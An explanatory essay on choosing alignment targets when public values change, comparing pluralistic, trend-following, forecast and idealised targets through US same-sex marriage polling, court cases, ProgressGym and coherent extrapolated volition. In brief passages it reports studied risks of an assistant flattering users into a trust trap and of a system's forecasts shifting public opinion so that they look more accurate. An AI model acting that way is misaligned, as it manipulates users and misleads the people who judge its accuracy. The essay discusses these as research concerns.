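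Reflective endorsement also requires choosing a date. In its formula, a person judges the past by the preferences they have at a final time $T$. Someone who supported same-sex marriage in 2022 and opposed it in 2026 might approve of a chatbot's behaviour if $T$ is 2022 and regret it if $T$ is 2026.

The paper proposes an untested framework and does not set the sizes of the limits. Kanwal and Tran accept that once preferences can change, alignment has no definite answer until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They discuss an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to avoid that decision by allowing only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every preference a person might have. Inaction always passes this test, so a system that used the test would probably often do nothing.

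### Representing the spread of views

A developer could instead stop looking for one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to represent disagreement. The table applies them to a user's question about whether same-sex marriage should be legal.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
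| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers in one response | Which views count as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | What people with that perspective think |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do | The share who hold each view |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the *Overton window*, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. It seems the best fit for a chatbot that explains public debates. A distributional model would tell about one user in three that same-sex marriage shouldn't be legal, which is useful for simulating a survey but strange in an adviser. Sorensen and colleagues recommend against distributional models where behaviour needs tight control.

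These forms of pluralism can conflict. Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training usually moved models' answers further from the spread of human answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) examined Llama 2, a model from 2023, on disputed yes-or-no questions. After alignment, the model presented both sides more often (more Overton pluralism), but its answers to the same question varied less (less distributional pluralism).

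Researchers have since trained models to present several views. An earlier system combined a base model with models of particular communities and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do all of this.

Evidence about different groups is still limited. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only four met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against human data. All four used a whole population, so none tested whether a model covered the views found reasonable within a particular country or subgroup.

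### The spread has a date too

Small changes in opinion matter less when a system presents several views. If support moves from 49% to 51%, a system that follows the majority reverses its default answer, while one that describes both sides hardly changes what it says. But the developer still needs to know which views people hold, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that any distribution of human opinion is an estimate that depends on when and how researchers collected the data.

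Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by surveying people and perhaps requiring a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 30%, a model would have left out the view that same-sex marriages should be valid in 1996, when it had 27% support in Gallup's poll. The model would have left out the opposing view from 2022 to 2025, when 28% or 29% held it, and included it again in 2026, when 32% did. A minimum of 25% would have kept both views in all those years, but on other questions it would also let in more views that most people find unreasonable.

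Misreporting can also cause a model to exclude a view that has enough support to count as reasonable. If 32% of people oppose same-sex marriage but an eighth of them claim to support it, the survey finds only 28% opposed, and the model with the 30% minimum treats the view as unreasonable. Opponents might then become even less willing to admit what they think.

Steerable models need current information about each group. A model asked to answer as a typical Republican should probably have supported same-sex marriage in 2022, when 55% of Republicans did, and opposed it in 2026, when 37% did.

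Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a group label without representing the group accurately. They suggest checking whether the label brings the model's answers closer to the group's real ones. Suppose 37% of Republicans support a policy, but a model estimates 65% support when the prompt names no group and 15% when it specifies Republicans. The label moves the estimate in the right direction but much too far, so the error falls only from 28 points to 22.

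Dividing the public into finer groups gives a more accurate picture of disagreement, but each group has fewer people. In Gallup's May 2026 poll (Gallup, 2026), support was 73% among college graduates and 59% among people with no more than a high school education. An estimate for a group of 300 people in such a poll would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, nearly as large as the list experiment's. If opinion in the group moved by 1.7 points a year, the averaging formula would again give three waves as the number to average, so the estimate for the smaller group would rely on older data.

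### Decisions that need one answer

A chatbot can describe both sides of the debate about same-sex marriage, but some tasks require a system to act on one view. A wedding speech can't take both sides. Adding a paragraph on why some people object is also a choice, and most couples would hate it. A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down, and an assistant filling in a form has to list a man's husband as his spouse or not. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining people's views into one is useful when a system must act, and they want developers to say whether they are describing opinion or deciding what to do about it.

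Sorensen and colleagues' proposal for such cases is to model a jury of different people and state openly how to combine their ratings. One family of rules they mention is

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\rho}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)},$$

where $u_i$ is juror $i$'s rating and $\rho$ sets how much extra weight the least satisfied jurors get. With $\rho = 0$, the result is the ordinary average. As $\rho$ grows, it approaches the lowest rating. (When $\rho = 1$, the rule uses the geometric mean instead.)

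Suppose 67% of jurors support same-sex marriage, the same share as in Gallup's 2026 poll, excluding people with no opinion. The ratings below are invented.

| Response | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wedding speech | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Speech with a note about objections | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |

The ordinary speech has the higher average rating, and the speech with the note has the higher lowest rating. With these ratings, the other speech would have the higher average once support passed 37.5%, which happened between Gallup's polls of 1996 and 2004. The result would still depend on the date of the survey, although the switch would come well before supporters became a majority.

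The lowest-rating rule would select the same speech in 1996 and 2026 because it doesn't count how many people hold each view. It is therefore far less sensitive to the survey date, but one objector in a jury of a thousand could put the note into every gay couple's wedding speech.

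## Following the direction of change or a projected endpoint

A system that followed majority opinion in 1996 would have sided against same-sex marriage, which most Americans supported 15 years later. A developer who wants to avoid such mistakes could look ahead in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- A **trend target** starts from present opinion and gives extra weight to the side that is gaining.
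- A **forecast endpoint** is the view that a forecaster expects people to hold at some later date, whatever brings them to it.
- An **idealised endpoint** is the view people would hold if they knew more and had thought harder, whether or not they ever get there.

Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and support is rising by two points a year because of a false rumour. Using a trend target means leaning towards the policy, and a straight-line forecast puts support at 60% in ten years. The idealised endpoint may be rejection, because people who knew the rumour was false would lose their reason for supporting the policy.

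### Trends as evidence in court

American judges have had to develop something close to a trend target for the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the amendment's meaning must come from "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Judges therefore compare a punishment with current standards rather than those of 1791, when the amendment was ratified.

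In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to the execution of people with an intellectual disability. In 1989, when only two states with the death penalty exempted such offenders, the Court had found too little evidence of a national consensus against executing them. By 2002, 18 states exempted them and none had repealed its exemption. The Court ruled 6–3 that these executions were unconstitutional.

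Eighteen states were still fewer than half of the 38 that had the death penalty. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". He found this consistency especially telling because laws against crime are usually far more popular than laws that protect violent criminals.

Besides the direction of change, the majority considered whether they had any reason to disagree with the legislatures, and concluded that they didn't. People with an intellectual disability are less to blame for what they do, the threat of execution is less likely to deter them, and they are more likely to confess to something they didn't do.

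Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. Besides denying that 18 states out of 38 could be a consensus, he attacked the use of a trend:

- **Only one direction was possible.** Fourteen years earlier, no death-penalty state had exempted these offenders. Any change had to be towards exemption, unless a state quickly repealed a law it had just passed.
- **The laws were too new.** The oldest was 14 years old, and states had passed more than half of them in the previous eight years.
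- **Trends reverse.** Scalia quoted Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's earlier account of the death penalty itself. Michigan abolished it in 1846, other states followed, and executions stopped completely for several years from 1968. A court in 1972 might have concluded that Americans had rejected the death penalty, and it would have been wrong.
- **Mistakes would be hard to undo.** If the Court had outlawed the death penalty in 1972 because of that trend, legislatures could probably never have revived it. Scalia insisted that the amendment "is not a ratchet" that makes a temporary consensus on leniency permanent.

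The majority partly answered the point about direction. In 1989 the Court had also allowed states to execute people for murders committed at 16 or 17. Over the next 13 years, only two states raised the minimum age, while 16 exempted people with an intellectual disability from execution. Both counts were likely to rise if they changed at all, so the difference in speed was informative even if their direction was not.

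The point about reversal is harder to answer, and O'Connor's history evidently didn't settle it even for her, since she joined the majority. Trends in opinion polls can reverse too. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, has fallen since 2022.

The justices also disagreed about polls, which the majority cited in a footnote as further support. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that none of the 27 polls gave the population surveyed or the sampling method, and that most used only a blanket question, which couldn't show whether people would accept such an execution in rare cases. He wanted to count only laws and jury decisions.

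An AI developer would have to choose which measure of change to follow, and that choice could reverse the result. In the 2000s, polls showed support for same-sex marriage rising while voters in many states approved bans. A target based on the trend in state law would have moved away from same-sex marriage in those years.

### The European version

Three weeks after *Atkins*, the European Court of Human Rights also relied on a trend in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin was a transgender woman. The National Health Service had paid for her surgery, but British law still treated her as a man, for example by making her pay national insurance until 65 instead of 60. The Court had rejected similar complaints against Britain in 1986, 1990 and 1998.

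This time the Court ruled for Goodwin. European countries still had no common approach to the practical consequences of recognising a change of sex, such as the effects on marriage and parenthood. The judges gave this less weight than the "clear and uncontested evidence of a continuing international trend" towards social acceptance and legal recognition. Part of that evidence came from Australia and New Zealand, which are outside the Court's jurisdiction.

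The trend in *Goodwin* had gone much further than the one in *Atkins*. *United Kingdom Transgender Win*, in Gay City News, reports that Britain was one of only four countries, out of 37 surveyed, that refused to record a change of sex on birth certificates. On that question, counting countries would have given the same answer as following the trend.

The European judges also gave reasons that didn't depend on any trend. They appealed to human dignity and personal autonomy, found it illogical for a state to fund surgery and then refuse to recognise the result, and saw no serious harm to the public from changing the law. They also warned that a court that never updates its reading of human rights can become an obstacle to reform, which is much the same reason researchers worry about AI systems with fixed values.

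QueerAF's *The historically pivotal court case you need to understand* reports that the Court used the trend argument again in a Czech case in June 2025, in nearly the same words. A court or developer that still relies on a "continuing" trend after 23 years should check that the trend hasn't stopped.

### ProgressGym and the prediction of moral change

The judges used trends to interpret the law of their own day. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could predict how values would change next. They worried that systems trained on today's preferences would entrench moral blind spots. Researchers can test methods for avoiding this on past periods, because the later values are already known.

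They built their test in three steps:

1. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a smaller and a larger language model to stand in for people of the time.
2. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions, using moral dilemmas and questionnaires.
3. They gave an alignment method the preferences of one century after another, and scored the AI system it produced.

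In the *Follow* test, a system scores well if its values are close to those of the current century. In *Predict*, it gets more credit for matching the values of centuries further ahead. In *Coevolve*, the system's answers also retrain the simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared simple following, which retrains the system on each new century's preferences, with two methods that extrapolate from past changes. The table gives the best score for each approach. Higher scores are better, and scores can be compared only within the same test.

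| Test | Training | Following | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | With a reward model | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow | Direct preference optimization | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict | With a reward model | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict | Direct preference optimization | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | With a reward model | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
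| Coevolve | Direct preference optimization | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Second-order extrapolation did best in three of the six rows, while the simpler first-order extrapolation did best in none. The highest score on the Predict test came from following, which makes no predictions. Many of the differences are small, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

The simulated people are a weak point, because the historical models reflected the actual trends in values only to a limited extent. More than 99% of the documents are in English. Each step also covers a century, whereas a developer needs to know how values will change in the next few years.

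Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction of change is better, but ProgressGym's Predict score rewards closeness to whatever views came later. If the 21st century had brought slavery back, a method that foresaw it would have scored well. The score therefore tests how well a method forecasts later views, and calling the result moral progress requires a separate argument that those views are better.

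Two 2026 papers continue parts of this work without predicting values. Freedman's system of simulated jurors adapts after opinion has changed. Tomašev and colleagues study the same two-way influence as the Coevolve test, but use equations instead of historical models. In their model, flattery makes a trust trap harder to escape because users don't notice that the assistant is out of date and keep relying on it. They also warn that, in practice, faster updating might make a system swing back and forth.

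### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes the best-known idealised endpoint. It describes what a superintelligent AI, rather than a chatbot, should do. A later summary on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the idea to extremely advanced systems whose builders are extremely confident that they can align them with complicated targets.

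The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is B.

In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. He tells himself he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

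Opponents of same-sex marriage might resemble Fred in either case. Some may have false beliefs about how children of gay couples turn out, and others may feel disgust that they wish they didn't feel. But someone with a settled religious conviction might learn every relevant fact and still be opposed. Yudkowsky replies to people who believe in a sacred text that if the text really is the source of all goodness, fully informed people would discover this and the AI would take it into account.

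Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. It leaves options open where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it asks a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely.

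Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that our wiser selves can more easily warn us off a mistake than push us into something we don't understand.

Yudkowsky was unsure about these rules. In a note in the same essay, he suggests that they may not belong in the AI's starting design, because a system that requires compromise from the start might have trouble adopting better rules later.

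An idealised endpoint is what people would think if they were informed, so it doesn't depend on how opinion actually changes. The fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2022 therefore doesn't refute the claim that informed people would support it, and no future poll could confirm that claim. Since nobody can carry out the extrapolation, a company that adopts this target may attribute its own opinions to a wiser public.

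Yudkowsky similarly warns that, in everyday life, people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere for someone's own good. A friend helping Fred should therefore go no further than Fred would readily agree to, and should accept his disagreement if he has already heard the argument. By that standard, a chatbot in 1996 could have corrected factual errors about gay couples, but its developer couldn't have claimed to speak for the 68% who opposed same-sex marriage.

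### When a change of opinion is evidence

Knowing that a view will win is not by itself a reason to think it is right. Someone who foresaw in 1925 that Germany would persecute its Jewish citizens had no reason to join in.

Defenders of using projected future values can reply that later generations often know more. Yudkowsky argues that moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and points out how recently Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus. If people change their minds because they have heard better arguments or seen what a policy does, their new view rests on more evidence than the old one, but this isn't true of a view that spreads because people fear disapproval.

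A simple calculation shows how much the cause matters. Suppose that when reasons and experience change people's minds, opinion moves towards the better view 70% of the time, and that when pressure does so, it is equally likely to move either way. Someone who starts out undecided then learns that opinion has moved towards a view. The probability that this view is the better one is

$$0.7q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.2q,$$

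where $q$ is the probability that reasons and experience caused the change. The answer is 70% if they certainly did, 60% if it's a toss-up, and 50% if the cause was pressure alone. The 70% is invented, and someone who thinks arguments usually lead people astray would choose a figure below 50%.

A poll doesn't measure $q$. On same-sex marriage, roughly a third of the rise in support came from generational replacement rather than from people changing their minds. List experiments suggest that few people were pretending to support it, but they can't detect people who sincerely adopted a view because everyone around them had. To estimate $q$, a developer would need evidence about why people changed their minds, such as interviews with the same people over several years.

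The line between reasons and pressure is also blurred. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change what smokers want. Few people would call all of this manipulation. A law against discrimination puts pressure on an employer to hire a gay applicant, and the employer then gains experience of working with that person. The distinction is still worth drawing, but a developer has plenty of room to classify changes as reasoned or pressured according to its own preferences.

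### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast of public opinion built into a widely used system could itself affect opinion, because the system would respond and act as if the expected view were already normal.

Let $b$ be the level that support would reach without the system, and $f$ the level its developer forecasts. If the system moves the public a fraction $a$ of the way towards the forecast, support will be

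$$(1-a)\,b + a f.$$

The forecast error therefore shrinks from $f-b$ to $(1-a)(f-b)$. Suppose the system had been in use before 2026 with the failed forecast of 78%, and support would have been 65% without its influence. If the system had moved support a quarter of the way to the forecast, support would have been about 68%, and the forecast would have missed by ten points instead of 13. The developer might conclude from the smaller error that the forecasting method was improving.

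Nobody knows a realistic value for $a$. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI in that study was arguing a case, so a chatbot that writes an ordinary wedding speech for two men probably influences each user much less, though it has many more users.

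No target is neutral, as a supporter of forecasts could point out, because every target influences people. Even a snapshot pulls them towards the opinions of its date. But a forecast creates an extra problem, because its influence makes it look more accurate. O'Connor worried similarly that once judges have declared a consensus and outlawed a practice, the country can no longer show that they were mistaken.

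A developer could partly guard against this by comparing the opinions of people who use the system a lot with those of similar people who hardly use it. The developer could also publish the forecast in advance but not let it influence the system's behaviour, at least until the forecasting method has a good record.

### When a favoured trend reverses

In 2015, supporters of same-sex marriage might have liked a trend target that gave extra weight to the side gaining support. Since 2023, the same rule would have favoured their opponents. A developer that followed the rise in support but ignores the fall is using Scalia's ratchet, and its real reason for supporting same-sex marriage must be something other than the trend.

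There may be good reasons of that kind. A couple who can't marry lose more than a neighbour who disapproves of their marriage, and couples who are already married have built their lives around being married. These are arguments for equal treatment whichever way opinion moves. They applied equally to the two men who wanted a wedding speech in 1996, when a trend target would have given them little support.

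Alternatively, the developer could attribute the rise to reasons and experience, and the fall to political pressure. The fall was concentrated among Republicans, while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes. But Democratic leaders had changed their position during the rise, and some of their voters may have followed them. The developer would have to apply the same test to both changes, and preferably write the test down before knowing which side it would favour.

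### Past, present and future selves

A developer could combine people's present and future values instead of choosing between them. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea for individuals. In a blog post, Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a child. Someone's present values may favour staying childless, but after becoming a parent they might be glad they adopted.

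Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values and to combine their judgments. According to a project summary from the University of Bristol, the model is the way we might combine several climate scientists' estimates of future sea level, by taking a weighted average:

$$U = \sum_i \beta_i u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is how good self $i$ judges an outcome to be, $\beta_i$ is the weight of that self, and the weights add up to one.

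Suppose a woman now rates adopting a child at 4 and staying childless at 6. If she adopted, she would later rate that life at 9. If she didn't, she would still rate the childless life at 6. With equal weight on her present and future ratings, adopting scores 6.5 and staying childless scores 6. With 80% of the weight on the present, adopting scores only 5, so she should stay childless. The main question of the book is how to set these weights.

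Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to personal assistants. They think an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences violates Pettigrew's principle, because it gives no weight to the user's future selves.

Pettigrew borrowed the method from groups, but it is harder to apply to a public than to one person because a public's members change. The woman who adopts for the sake of her future self will become that self, whereas if 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, about 36% of the public is replaced over 30 years. Weighting past opinion therefore gives votes to people who have died, and weighting future opinion gives votes to people who may not have been born.

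The people harmed are also different from those who benefit later. Someone who makes a sacrifice now can benefit from it later in their own life. But if a system had refused to help a gay couple in 1996 out of respect for older opinion, a man in that couple who died in 2005 would not have benefited from the acceptance of gay couples in 2022.

In a later article, Pettigrew discusses nudges, small changes that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Similarly, a favourable poll in 2040 about how AI systems behaved in 2026 wouldn't prove that they had behaved well, because the systems may have changed the public's values.

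Pettigrew's method therefore lets a developer state clearly how much weight past, present and future opinion receive, but it doesn't show that past or future publics are entitled to any weight.

### Same-sex marriage from 1996, 2012 and 2026

The table applies each proposal to the figures a developer could have had at the time. The trend target adds four years of recent change to present support. The forecast endpoint extends a straight line for 14 years. The weighted average gives half its weight to present support and a quarter each to an earlier poll and the forecast.

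| | 1996 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present support | 27% | 48% | 65% |
| Recent change per year | +1.8 points | +2.2 | −1.5 |
| Trend target | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| Forecast endpoint, 14 years ahead | 52% | 78% | 44% or 83% |
| Weighted average of past, present and future | 30% | 52% | 61% or 71% |
| What Gallup found 14 years later | 44% | 65% | – |

The 1996 column combines Gallup's figure with the 13% approval that Baunach reported for 1988. The two surveys asked different questions, so the pace is a rough estimate. The 2012 column uses Pew surveys from 2006 and 2012, and the 2026 column uses Gallup surveys.

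Suppose the system writes an ordinary wedding speech for two men when its target is above 50%, and adds a note about people's objections when the target is below 50%. In 1996, the system would have added the note if it had used either the trend target or the weighted average. The forecast endpoint would have been just above 50%, so the system would have written the ordinary speech. But a forecast for 12 years ahead instead of 14 would have been 48%, and the system would have added the note.

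Looking ahead made the most practical difference in 2012. Support in Pew's survey was just under half that year, so a system that followed present opinion would have added the note. Following any of the forward-looking targets would have led to the ordinary speech. Gallup's later polls did find majority support, although the forecast was 13 points too high for 2026.

A forecast made in 2026 depends on which years the developer extrapolates from. Extending the fall since 2022 gives 44% support in 2040, while extending a line from 1996 through 2026 gives 83%. A developer who chose the recent fall would have its system add objections to gay couples' wedding speeches now, when 65% of Americans support same-sex marriage, because a majority might oppose it in 2040. The trend target is less sensitive to this choice. Under it, the system would still write the ordinary speech, and would continue to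 do so for several years if support kept falling at the same pace.

The idealised endpoint has no row because no one can calculate it, but the evidence about it changed. In 1996, no country let same-sex couples marry, so informed people would have had to rely on arguments and on what they knew of unmarried couples. By 2012, they could look at several countries and American states where same-sex couples had married, and by 2026 at more than ten years of same-sex marriage across the United States. A developer could use that record to correct false predictions about the effects of same-sex marriage.

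Some disagreement would probably remain at all three dates, because some religious objections don't depend on predictions. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't say what an AI should do about marriage. Its rule about strength of preference might favour a couple who badly want to marry over a larger number of people who mildly disapprove, but many opponents in 1996 felt strongly too. If the extrapolated wishes still diverged, a system could follow the advice to leave options open by writing the speech the couple asked for and also helping a priest write a sermon against such marriages.
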